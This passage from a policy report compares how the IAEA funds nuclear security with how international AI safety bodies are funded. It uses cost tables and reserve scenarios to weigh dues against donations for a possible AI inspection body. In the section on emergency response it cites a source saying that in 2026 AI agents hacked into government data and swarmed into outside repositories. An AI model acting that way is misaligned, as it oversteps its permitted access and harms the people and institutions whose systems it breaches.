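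The penalty for unpaid dues falls mostly on poor countries. In September 2015, eleven states were far enough behind to lose their votes, including Cambodia, Jamaica, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The agency offers such states payment plans, and five countries had one at the time.

The United Nations has a similar rule, with similar results. By January 2026 Venezuela had lost its vote in the General Assembly over a debt of $38 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. The United States owed nearly $2.2 billion but kept its vote because its unpaid bills went back only to the end of 2024. The rule measures a debt against the member's own dues, regardless of how much the debt harms the organisation.

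According to Carlson and Tilemann, the threat of losing the vote has so far been enough to deter prolonged default at the IAEA. It can't have deterred the eleven states in 2015, but it may well deter the largest payers, which have more influence to lose. A faster penalty might deter late payment too. But it would be harder to adopt, because the members that pay late would have a say, and it would punish poor countries sooner unless it exempted them.

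### Who pays, and on what terms

Dues spread the cost better than donations do. The United States and China together pay 45 per cent of the regular budget. If they split that equally, their squared shares alone would give a concentration index of 0.10. An unequal split would raise the index, as would adding the other members' shares. The regular budget is therefore at least as concentrated as a fund with ten equal payers, while the Nuclear Security Fund in July 2003 was as concentrated as a fund with two.

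If members added the €43.0 million that the agency seeks from donors for security in 2026 to their dues, many governments that have never given to the Fund would have to pay something. At UN rates, the United States would owe €9.5 million and China €8.6 million. At the IAEA's own rates, the two would together owe about €19 million, nearly half of the new money, but both countries have been paying their dues late.

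Dues do less to free the agency from pressure. A member can't earmark its share, but a large payer can withhold it. Carlson and Tilemann call the payment delays "bullying behaviour" and fear that such conduct will influence the agency's programmes. They give no example of a demand that either government made in return for payment, and there may not have been one. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, agencies and commissions, so the American delays may reflect a general distrust of such bodies. Withholding is also less precise than earmarking. A donor can decline to fund a project it dislikes, but a member that withholds dues to stop one project also reduces funding for work it supports.

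The table brings together the evidence on both kinds of money.

| | Assessed dues | Donations to the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | The United States and China owe about 45% | The United States pledged 67% by July 2003; there are no complete figures for 2024 |
| Conditions | None on use, but a large payer can withhold | Donors restrict about nine tenths |
| Volatility of the annual sum | Frozen at the same amount for 2025 to 2027 | Allotments ranged from €20 million to €94 million in 2019–2024 |
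| Payment on time | 92.8% in 2013; at least two thirds for 2025 | About 70% of pledges in 2002–2004 |
| If a government does not pay | It still owes the money and may lose its vote | It owes nothing |
| Reserve | About two weeks' spending in 2014 | About two years' spending at the end of 2024, much of it restricted |
| Political cost | Members must agree to raise dues or cut other work | A few willing donors are enough, but the agency must keep asking |

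The case for dues is strongest if a few donors provide most of the voluntary money and attach narrow conditions to it. It is weaker if one or two members also owe much of the dues and are willing to withhold them.

### The price of moving security into the regular budget

Even governments that criticise voluntary funding have not insisted on replacing it. In May 2026 the European Union told a Board committee that nuclear security remained "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding" (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, 2026). In the same statement, it warned that repeated zero nominal growth budgets would not be sustainable, but accepted another for 2027 in the interest of consensus. It may have judged that a long budget fight would do more harm than a frozen budget. But nuclear security cannot move into the regular budget while even its supporters agree to hold that budget down.

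Adding the €43.0 million to assessed dues would raise them by almost 10 per cent, and members had recently refused much smaller increases that would only have kept up with inflation.

In 2016 Findlay proposed a broader deal to get around this deadlock. The regular budget would take over both the Nuclear Security Fund and the Technical Cooperation Fund, giving developing countries reliable funding for development projects and Western governments reliable funding for nuclear security. To reassure the main payers that technical cooperation would not crowd out inspections, members would fix the ratio of the safeguards budget to the technical cooperation budget, for example at 60 to 40. Donors could still fund useful extras, but not essential work.

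Findlay thought such a bargain was becoming possible. Spending on verification and on technical cooperation had been rising roughly together for a decade, so a fixed ratio would mostly confirm what was already happening. The major donors were also paying far more than their dues.

The idea was hard to sell because of its cost. With the sums planned for 2026, moving nuclear security and the core money for technical cooperation into the regular budget would raise dues by €135 million, or 31 per cent. At a ratio of 60 to 40, technical cooperation would need another €22 million. Much of this would replace money that governments already give, so their total spending would rise by less. But governments that can now refuse each request would have to accept a permanent charge. Ten years after Findlay made the proposal, dues still cover only about 15 per cent of the security programme, and technical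 cooperation depends on voluntary payments.

A much smaller transfer might solve one of the programme's worst problems, which is that permanent staff are hard to fund with donations. Doubling the regular budget for security from €7.3 million to €14.6 million would add 1.7 per cent to dues. The agency could spend the extra money on permanent staff and leave equipment, training courses and other separate projects to donors. The programme would still depend on donors, but the agency could keep experienced people through a bad year for donations, as long as members paid their dues. Zero nominal growth rules out even this change unless the money comes from another programme.

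### Reserves and an endowment

To cope with late dues, the IAEA Secretariat has proposed raising the agency's reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to one twelfth of the regular budget, which is about €37 million, or one month's spending. The EU's member states agreed in May 2026, with the details to follow in 2027. If the United States and China paid nothing and everyone else paid on time, the reserve would replace their money for a little over two months. It would not cover the nine months from 1 January until October, when the American payment usually begins to arrive. The increase is still worth making because it would give the agency time to reschedule work instead of stopping it suddenly.

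Findlay wanted a separate nuclear emergency fund, mainly for accidents and unexpected inspections. After the Fukushima accident, the agency staffed its emergency centre around the clock for 54 days with about 200 people. Its work on the accident later used up all the uncommitted money in the 2012 safety and security budget, and the agency had to take more from other programmes.

He suggested two sources for this fund. The agency could keep unspent money that it now returns to governments, which came to €2.8 million of donations in 2014 and up to $1 million of dues in some years. Rich members could also contribute what they would save if the agency abolished shielding, poorer members' discount on the safeguards part of their dues. The seven richest payers would have saved €4.7 million in 2015. Together these sources would have raised a little over €8 million a year, enough to help in an emergency.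 At that rate the fund would have needed about fifteen years to match the dues outstanding in May 2026. The fund would now collect less, because the agency left only about €1 million of its regular budget unspent in 2025.

Ending the discounts known as shielding would have made the scale of assessed dues fairer. Greece lost its discount in 2012 and could not get it back when its economy collapsed, while the much richer Saudi Arabia kept one. Findlay wanted to end the discounts at once for everyone except the least developed countries, but members kept to their gradual phase-out. Ending them would not have raised more money for the regular budget or made dues steadier. China received the largest discount, so ending it shifts more of the cost to a member that now pays late.

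An endowment would be the most independent source, because the agency would invest the donations and spend only the income. If the agency could safely spend 4 per cent of the endowment a year, it would need about €1.1 billion to replace the €43.0 million it seeks for security. That is more than seven times what donors gave for its fuel bank. Findlay proposed using an endowment only for extraordinary needs with long-term benefits, and the agency's 2026 budget does not include one among its sources of income.

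### Longer pledges and more donors

Multi-year pledges would keep the present system but make planning easier. If donors gave the whole €43.0 million in one-year gifts, the agency would have to raise all of it again every year. With four-year grants that started in different years, only about €11 million would come up for renewal each year. The European Union already gives this way.

Other governments may find it harder to promise money several years ahead. Many parliaments approve spending one year at a time, so a ministry can announce its intentions for later years but can't guarantee the money. The freeze on American foreign aid in 2025 showed that a new government can suspend programmes its predecessors supported for decades. Because the agency isn't allowed to spend a pledge before the donor pays, a four-year promise helps most if each instalment arrives at the start of the year.

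Finding more donors would help too, though less if their gifts rise and fall together. But governments willing to fund security work can do so through other channels. Findlay notes that Canada had spent more than C$1 billion through the G8 Global Partnership. A finance ministry that has already paid for that much security work abroad may see little reason to give the IAEA more.

A donor can also use a gift to attract others. NTI offered money for the fuel bank on condition that other donors matched it, which gave governments a reason to contribute before the offer lapsed. Matching could work for a training centre or a stock of detectors. It suits annual running costs less well, because the agency would need a new offer every year and would lose the first donor's gift too if others did not respond.

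Countries that will soon create new work for the agency could pay part of the cost in advance. NTI's *Safeguarding a nuclear energy boom* suggests a "newcomers fund", to which states planning their first reactors would contribute for the safeguards work they will need. A similar fund for nuclear security would bring in governments with an obvious interest in protecting their new plants. A fair contribution would be harder to calculate, though, because the agency has to inspect a new reactor but advises on its security only if the country asks.

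### Private money

In 2015 the Partnership for a Secure America, a bipartisan organisation in Washington, proposed that the IAEA raise money from companies, foundations and other donors outside government. Its working group, with members from 17 countries, made ten recommendations, which World Nuclear News described in *IAEA could benefit from non-state funding, says report*. The most important was a comprehensive strategy for raising money from sources other than member states. The group also suggested the Director General recruit a team of corporate executives to raise funds. It thought the problem was partly cultural, because the agency had little experience of fundraising and the public knew little about its work outside inspections.

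In 2015 the IAEA appointed its first resource mobilisation officer, and its Board received guidelines stating that partners should gain no influence over the agency's decisions. The Fund now has many non-governmental donors, but most of their gifts have come from exhibitors at the agency's conferences.

Eleven years after the working group's report, a resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives made much the same request. H.Res. 1210, which Representative Bill Foster and ten colleagues introduced on 23 April 2026, encourages the United States and other members to develop a strategy for private contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund. It criticises voluntary funding as unpredictable, but it calls for support for the Fund, not for moving nuclear security into the regular budget. The House referred it to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. The resolution only expresses an opinion and would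 provide no money even if adopted. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 if the House has not acted.

Other international bodies have tried harder to raise private money, with modest results. Findlay found that the private sector provided $5.5 million to the United Nations Environment Programme in 2012, or 2.5 per cent of its budget. Of this, $3.1 million came through a partnership with more than 200 banks, insurers and investment firms. The partnership had 32 full-time staff and raised less than $100,000 for each of them, so it may have brought in little more than it cost, although its staff also did other work. If private donors covered 2.5 per cent of the IAEA's nuclear security programme, they would provide about €1.3 million a year, less than the European Union gives now.

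The International Civil Aviation Organization earned $5 million in 2014 by selling data and services to industry. The IAEA has less to sell in nuclear security because its most valuable information there is often confidential.

Private donors may also have a commercial interest in the agency's advice. A company that makes radiation detectors could profit if the agency recommended its equipment to border police, and a reactor operator might prefer less demanding guidance on guards and barriers. The agency's rules require it to protect its independence and avoid seeming to endorse a partner's products. These rules are easier to follow when a company lends equipment for one course than when the programme needs the company's money to keep going. The agency allows only its external auditor to examine its accounts, which may deter a foundation that wants to check for itself how the agency spent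 its gift.

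## How international AI safety work is funded now

Governments pay for four main international efforts on AI safety: a scientific report, a network of national institutes, a United Nations expert panel with a yearly conference, and a partnership at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Each is funded differently, and only the OECD partnership is known to charge its members a fee.

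With a pooled budget, several governments pay into one account and spend the money under joint rules, as IAEA members do with their dues. A network can manage without one because each government keeps its own institute, pays its own staff and lends some of their time to joint work. When a member leaves a network, the others lose its expertise but keep their own money, whereas the departure of a large contributor from a pooled body removes part of the funding for shared staff. However, a pooled body can hire people for work that no single government wants to do, and a network without a fund cannot.

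### A report that depends on Britain

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. It doesn't recommend policies. Thirty countries agreed to the project at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025.

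Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, houses the secretariat that organises the writing and review of the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK Government's press release *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they find "a suitable long-term international home". France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, said that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term", but the secretariat stayed with Britain, according to the same press release. A year later it was still at the Institute, and Britain had also commissioned the 2026 edition, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026).

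Work on the report continues between editions. According to the contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), planning ran from February to July 2025, so it began in the same month that governments met in Paris to discuss the previous edition.

Britain is evidently the main funder, but it may not be the only one. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists thirteen secretariat staff, eight at the Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The list doesn't show who pays the five at Mila. The British announcements don't give the secretariat's cost. If each of the eight Institute staff cost £100,000 a year, including overheads, and worked on nothing else, the total would be £800,000 a year. That is only a guess at the scale, and it leaves out the Quebec staff, translation and any payments to writers.

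The British government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the report's content, but it is the report's main funder and its employees helped to organise the review. Bengio and the writers considered all the comments they received and decided which to use. Representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD sit on the report's advisory panel, which gives other governments some view of how Britain runs the process.

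### Institutes that pay their own staff

The AI Security Institute also represents Britain in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are institutes and government offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They share knowledge about how to test advanced AI and try to agree on good practice.

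In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have since met in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator, but mentioned no membership fee, joint budget or fixed term. The network may have no common fund, and it could work without one if each government paid for its own experts and the coordinator arranged the meetings.

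The UK AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. That is more than the €50.3 million the IAEA planned for its entire nuclear security programme in 2026, including donations it had yet to raise. But most of a national institute's spending may be unrelated to the network. The members' budgets cannot be added up and treated as a joint fund, because each government decides how much of its institute's time goes to shared work.

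The Institute does take part in one pooled scheme, the Alignment Project, in which a coalition of partners funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute reports that by February 2026 the project's total funding had reached £27 million and it was supporting 60 projects. However, the scheme gives grants to researchers and does not fund the network.

### Borrowed staff and donors at the United Nations

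On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Governments, companies and others meet at the Global Dialogue for up to two days a year to discuss the Panel's report and possible cooperation.

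The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave them no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources and mandates", so UN offices have to do the work with the people and money they already have. It also encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, for example towards travel from developing countries. A draft from July (United Nations, 2025) already had almost identical wording.

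Other choices keep the cost down. The Dialogue takes place alongside larger UN events, and the Panel's members are unpaid, according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, an analysis by the American think tank AEI. Staff from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO organise the Panel's meetings and help with its reports, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

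If compulsory dues pay some of these salaries, UN members help fund the Panel whether or not they support it. The United States, which is assessed the largest share of UN dues, has objected to the Panel. An American representative quoted by the Inquirer said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States was already far behind on its UN dues in January 2026, the month before the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, so the "existing resources" were scarce from the start.

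Relying on existing staff also affects who runs the secretariat. Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the wider UN system. He also describes UN bodies competing for shrinking donations, and even lobbying governments for stronger mandates at one another's expense. The Office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the other two agencies. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval.

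The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write that the report names as funders Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology sector. They found no amounts, no conditions and no indication of how much of the support came as money and how much in kind.

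The General Assembly asked for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", but did not require donors to disclose sums or terms. A list of names may therefore satisfy the wording of the resolution without serving its purpose. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish amounts and conditions, and donors to pay into a pooled or ring-fenced fund so that no government's gift corresponds to a particular piece of work. They do not treat the missing details as proof that donors influenced the report. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

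In September, Ahmed (2026) made the harsher allegation, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose technology it assesses. This is the outlet's own claim, and such ties would not by themselves show that money had changed the Panel's findings. Any influence would be easier to judge if the Panel published the size and terms of each gift.

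Donors also have to consider how long the Panel will last. The General Assembly may decide on the Panel's future at a review scheduled for 2027, before the first members' three-year terms end in early 2029. A government that could promise money for three years may well prefer to wait for the review.

### Dues at the OECD

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) promotes the responsible development and use of AI. Its task is broader than safety, but the expert groups that joined it from the OECD included one on AI incidents and one on risk and accountability.

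GPAI began as an initiative separate from the OECD, which hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a replacement that year and extended the arrangement by six months. They then considered moving the secretariat out of the OECD, but in July 2024 they merged GPAI with the OECD's AI work.

The merger gave the secretariat a pooled budget. According to the founding note from GPAI (2024), most of the money comes from the core budget of the OECD's AI programme, to which all OECD countries contribute. GPAI members outside the OECD pay a flat annual fee of €20,000, compared with €54,000 under the old arrangement. Running one secretariat instead of two made the lower fee possible. OECD financial rules apply, so members did not have to negotiate a separate funding agreement.

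Six of the 44 countries listed in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Their fees total €120,000 a year, which would probably pay for only one or two officials. Unlike IAEA dues, the fee is flat and does not depend on the size of a country's economy, so Senegal pays as much as India.

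Countries can choose whether to join GPAI, but members have to pay. Members participate on an equal footing, whatever they pay. They approve the work programme and budget by consensus, so Senegal can block a proposal that the United States supports. The budget then has to fit into the overall OECD budget.

Governments can still fund specific projects through additional voluntary contributions, and the country that chairs the annual ministerial meeting normally pays for it. Canada, France and Japan also fund expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. These centres can carry out projects outside the agreed programme, but such projects get no money from the common budget and must use a separate brand. Projects that individual governments favour therefore don't take money from the work that members chose together.

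### The terms side by side

"Not stated" in the table marks points that the official documents discussed above leave open.

| | Safety Report | Network of institutes | UN Panel and Dialogue | OECD and GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise evidence on general-purpose AI | Improve testing of advanced AI | Assess research and hold a yearly conference | Develop policy advice and joint projects |
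| Compulsory payment | No | No fee announced | No new dues, but existing UN staff do the work | Yes, for countries that join |
| Largest payer | Britain, apparently | Each government pays for its own institute | Not stated | Not stated for the AI programme |
| Conditions | No influence on content, according to Britain | Not stated | Contributions must be public; donors' terms not stated | OECD financial rules; extra gifts can support one project |
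| Length of commitment | Until countries agree on a permanent home | Not stated | Possible decision on its future in 2027 | Annual dues with no stated end |
| Published sum | None for the secretariat | No joint sum; £66 million a year for the British institute | No amounts for the named donors | €20,000 a year from each member outside the OECD |

These figures are too incomplete to calculate a concentration index for any of the four. If Britain paid the whole cost of the Safety Report, the report's index would be 1, the highest possible, but it is unclear whether Britain paid for the Quebec staff. The IAEA was more open about the early Nuclear Security Fund, since its 2003 list gave an amount for every donor. The UN Panel has existed in its present form only since February 2026, so it may still publish a similar list.

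### The question of an agency

The United Nations has also considered the idea of a more powerful body. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory group on AI, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The group proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and discussed the question "An international AI agency?" in a separate part of the report. It also proposed a "Global fund for AI", but listed it with the measures for sharing the technology's benefits, not in the discussion of an agency.

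In 2025 governments adopted the proposals for a panel and a dialogue, neither of which can set or enforce rules, so their resolution's funding terms cover an annual report and a two-day conference but not a permanent staff of inspectors.

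## What the Fund's record implies for an international AI safety body

No international body yet inspects AI companies, but some people have proposed one modelled on the IAEA. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is among them, according to Lawfare. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would monitor countries' own rules for the most advanced AI and help to harmonise them. IAEA members pay for most of the agency's inspections through dues. An AI body could still end up with the arrangement the agency uses for nuclear security, because donations are often the quickest money to find. The case against that arrangement has three premises and a conclusion:

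1. The Nuclear Security Fund's money comes from few donors, carries conditions and varies from year to year.
2. This has harmed the agency's nuclear security work.
3. An AI body that relied on donations would have the same problems, for the same reasons.
4. So governments should pay for an AI body in some other way.

### How far the nuclear evidence goes

There is strong evidence that the Fund's money comes mostly from a few donors, carries conditions and is unsteady, although the only complete list of donors and amounts dates from 2003. The evidence that this has caused harm is weaker. Donors' conditions left some regions short of money in the early years, and late payments delayed missions and hiring. But spending rose every year from 2020 to 2024, even though income fluctuated.

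Holgate (2025), a former American ambassador to the agency, wrote in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that the Fund's resources and its group of donors were shrinking. The agency was struggling to offer all the training it had planned for its new centre. It carried out only three advisory missions on physical protection in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic.

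Some of this is hard to reconcile with the agency's figures, which show more donors in 2024 than in 2023 and five completed missions in the year to June 2025. A fall in missions could also mean that fewer governments asked for one. Unreliable money has clearly disrupted parts of the programme, but nobody has measured how much more the agency would have achieved if the same sum had arrived steadily and without restrictions.

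### What nuclear security and AI safety have in common

A country can benefit from AI safety without paying for it. If an international body developed a reliable test of whether an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon, countries that had paid nothing would be safer too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) calls AI safety a public good and warns that it may be underfunded by default for this reason. A group of scientists used the same term in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A government may still pay to study the models its own ministries and companies use, whether or not others join in, but it has the same reason as an IAEA member to hold back from giving to a common budget.

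Few governments could replace a large donor that left. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, counted only about 40 companies able to develop the most capable models, and noted that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the hardware supply. The governments that host these industries are likely to have the most expertise and the strongest interest in the subject.

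Countries also dispute how much authority international bodies should have over nuclear security and AI. According to Holgate, the traditional critics of the IAEA's role in nuclear security have become more aggressive, trying to weaken resolutions that members had already agreed on and blocking a consensus on the conclusions of the agency's 2024 security conference. The United States has refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. Curl asks why a country that can write standards and export controls with a few allies would defer to an "IAEA for AI". Governments that doubt a body's authority are unlikely to give it much money, so the governments that support it have to pay.

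### Where the two differ

The United States and China would probably be the largest funders of an AI safety body and also host the most companies it would examine, which would give them a conflict of interest. This conflict is milder in nuclear security, because the IAEA advises countries at their invitation and much of the donors' money helps other countries. It is milder even in safeguards. The United States and China owe the IAEA the most dues, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states and doesn't require them to accept the full inspections it requires of other members.

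AI companies could offer to fund an international safety body themselves. Private gifts to the Nuclear Security Fund have been small, and few companies have an obvious reason to give more, but AI companies have both a reason to fund a safety body and the money to do it. In 2024 the largest technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so €100 million a year would be a minor expense. An AI body might therefore raise money easily but struggle to find donors without a stake in its results.

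AI models can also change faster than the IAEA plans its spending. The IAEA published its programme for 2026 and 2027 in July 2025, planning up to 29 months ahead, while AI developers can release or alter a model within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes companies changing their products without giving outside assessors early access. A change may come from further training, a cheaper way of running the model or a new way of coordinating several copies of it, and it can make an assessment out of date even if the product keeps the same name.

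Legislators have not settled how often to repeat the checks. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, while a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require an assessment every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). On the six-month schedule, a body with the IAEA's two-year budget cycle would assess each developer four times before its members next set its programme.

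Voluntary money would not necessarily help the body keep up with changes in AI better than a two-year budget would. Unrestricted gifts would let it move quickly to a new problem, but the Nuclear Security Fund receives few of them. A four-year grant for testing one type of model could become as outdated as the budget.

An AI safety body funded by donations would probably share the Fund's weaknesses, and its inspections would also have a conflict of interest that the Fund largely avoids. Donations might still suit some of its work.

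### Which tasks could rely on donations

The choice depends mainly on how much damage a funding gap would do and whether the results could anger the funders. Curl's cost ranges below are based on the budgets of 20 existing international organisations and roughly indicate the annual cost of an AI body with a similar function.

| Task | Annual cost | Effect of a six-month gap | Suitable money |
|---|---|---|---|
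| Training and help on request | No estimate | Postponed courses and visits | Donations, including earmarked ones |
| Scientific assessment | $5–50 million | A late report | Donations from many sources |
| Shared test methods | $50–500 million for bodies that coordinate standards and policy | Assessors keep using old tests | Experts on loan from national institutes, plus dues for a small permanent team |
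| Inspection or verification | $50–500 million | Nobody checks new systems | Dues or a compulsory levy |
| Emergency response | $100 million–1 billion | No help during an attack or failure | A reserve that members fill in advance |

Training is the safest task to fund through voluntary donations, because postponing a course does limited damage and the results embarrass nobody. But the difficulties at the IAEA's training centre suggest that donors who will pay for a building may not pay to run it.

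A scientific report can offend a donor, but it is cheap enough for many donors to share the cost. If twenty donors each gave €1 million to a €20 million programme, losing one would cut its income by 5 per cent. The body would probably need more money than the UN's climate panel, which spends about $10 million a year and relies on volunteers to write reports every five to seven years. Curl expects that an AI body would have to publish reports more often and pay its experts.

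Scientists have also found ways to take money from an industry with a stake in their findings. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and motor manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. According to Kalkar and colleagues, two committees evaluate the institute's projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. A similar arrangement could work for a report on AI risks, whose reasoning outsiders can check against published evidence. It would work less well for an inspection based on secret company data.

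Work on shared test methods needs skilled people more than a large common budget. In July 2025, Britain, Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission announced a joint exercise to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The United States belonged to the same network of institutes, but *Frontier AI Auditing* does not list it as a participant. Such an exercise can go ahead without American money if each institute pays for its own work.

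Inspection is the hardest task to fund with donations. An inspector may have to report that a donor's most successful company has broken the rules, and a gap in inspections can leave questions that later visits can't answer. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge in Iran for reasons other than money, but the case shows how damaging an interruption can be.

Emergency response also needs dependable money, because a body that only starts asking for donations after an attack will respond late. Kalkar and colleagues note that in 2026 AI agents hacked into government data and swarmed into outside repositories. A body responding to such an incident might have to name a company or country that pays part of its budget. According to Curl, some observers thought that the World Health Organization, which gets over 75 per cent of its budget from voluntary contributions, delayed declaring the coronavirus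 pandemic an emergency for fear of losing China's money. This suspicion is unproven, but an AI body's warnings would be less useful if people had the same suspicion about them.

### How the IAEA divides the cost of inspections

The IAEA makes a similar distinction within safeguards. Its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while better tools and methods depend heavily on donations and gifts in kind, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). In 2026 the regular budget covers most planned operational spending on safeguards but only €1.0 million (8 per cent) of the €12.1 million planned for capital investment, so the agency has to find the rest elsewhere.

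A separate budget line covers other verification activities. For example, the agency's Statute allows it to help check arms control agreements if states ask and the Board approves. The regular budget provides €3.2 million for this line in 2026, or 39 per cent of the total, and the agency seeks the other €5.0 million from donors. So even verification can depend on donations if it falls outside the agency's routine inspections.

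This division is partly sensible, because inspections the agency owes under a treaty have to take place, while developing a better camera can usually wait. But some of the work that depends on donors is not optional. The agency lists 17 capabilities it most needs outside help with. Some are new, such as methods for inspecting small reactors and reactors on ships. Others keep existing work going, such as replacing critical instruments in the laboratories that analyse environmental samples, or restoring essential functions after a massive cyberattack. The list is probably better explained by frozen dues than by any principle about what donors should fund.

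Many of the donors are subject to inspection themselves. Twenty-three states, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, run programmes that support safeguards, as does the European Commission. The agency inspects the nuclear industries of all three countries. This weakens the argument that an examiner must never accept help from those it examines. The agency's inspectors have a legal right of access and a budget funded by dues, so if a government withdraws its support, the development of new tools slows but inspections continue.

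The IAEA wants some donors to commit to sustained support for areas such as training and laboratories. It is also exploring a fund through which companies could contribute money, services or equipment to innovation projects.

An AI body should be careful about copying this division between dues and donations. A radiation detector can remain useful for years, but a test designed for one generation of AI models may reveal little about the next. If dues paid the inspectors and donations paid for new tests, a drop in donations could leave the inspectors without useful tests to run. Developing tests would be part of the body's core work, so dues would have to pay for at least some of it.

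### An example with €100 million a year

A hypothetical AI safety body spends €100 million a year, in equal monthly amounts, and has an unrestricted reserve of €25 million. Its members consider three ways to fund the body.

In the first design, all the money comes from donations, divided among donors as it was in the Nuclear Security Fund in July 2003, when the largest donor pledged 67.2 per cent. In the second, all the money comes from dues, and the two largest payers together owe 45 per cent, as the United States and China do at the IAEA. If they divide this in proportion to their UN rates, their shares are 23.6 and 21.4 per cent.

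The mixed design raises €60 million from dues on the same scale and €40 million from donations. No donor may give more than €6 million, which is 15 per cent of the donations. If the largest payer of dues also gives the maximum donation, it pays €20.1 million in total, of which €14.1 million is dues.

When a payer stops paying, the body uses its reserve to fill the gap. In the all-donation design, the gap is €67.2 million a year, or €5.6 million a month, so the €25 million reserve lasts about four and a half months. The table gives the same calculation for the other designs and adds the case where the second-largest payer also stops.

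| Design | Annual income left if the largest payer stops | Reserve lasts | Annual income left if the two largest stop | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All donations | €32.8 million | 4.5 months | €19.4 million | 3.7 months |
| All dues | €76.4 million | 12.7 months | €55.0 million | 6.7 months |
| Mixed, with a cap | €79.9 million | 14.9 months | €61.0 million | 7.7 months |

The all-donation design is by far the weakest. The mixed design is only slightly more resilient than the all-dues design, because the same governments are the largest payers of both dues and donations. Its main advantage is that members have to agree on only €60 million of compulsory payments instead of €100 million. If they spend the dues on inspections, emergency response and new tests, the body can keep doing its essential work even if every donor stops giving. An all-dues body would lose nothing in that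 case, but its members might never agree on the full sum.

The cap also has a disadvantage, because it limits the largest gifts without making anyone else give more. If the all-donation body accepted no more than €15 million from any one donor, its largest donor would give €15 million instead of €67.2 million, and the total would fall to €47.8 million unless others gave more. A cap of 15 per cent of the money actually raised would also reduce the next three donors' gifts, and the total would fall to about €23 million. One compromise would be to let a donor exceed the cap but put the excess into the reserve. At €52.2 million a year, the excess would fill the €25 million reserve in about six months.

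A reserve also has to be free of conditions. In 2024, 9 per cent of gifts to the Nuclear Security Fund were in the least restricted category. If only that share of the reserve were flexible, the body funded entirely by donations would have €2.25 million to fill the gap, enough for about twelve days.

Late payment does less damage than refusal. If the two largest payers of dues both paid late but everyone else paid on 1 January, the other members' €55 million would last until mid-July. The reserve would then cover costs until mid-October, about when the American payment to the IAEA usually starts to arrive. If members set aside €5 million a year, the reserve would take five years to build, so it would offer little protection at first.

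### Money from those under examination

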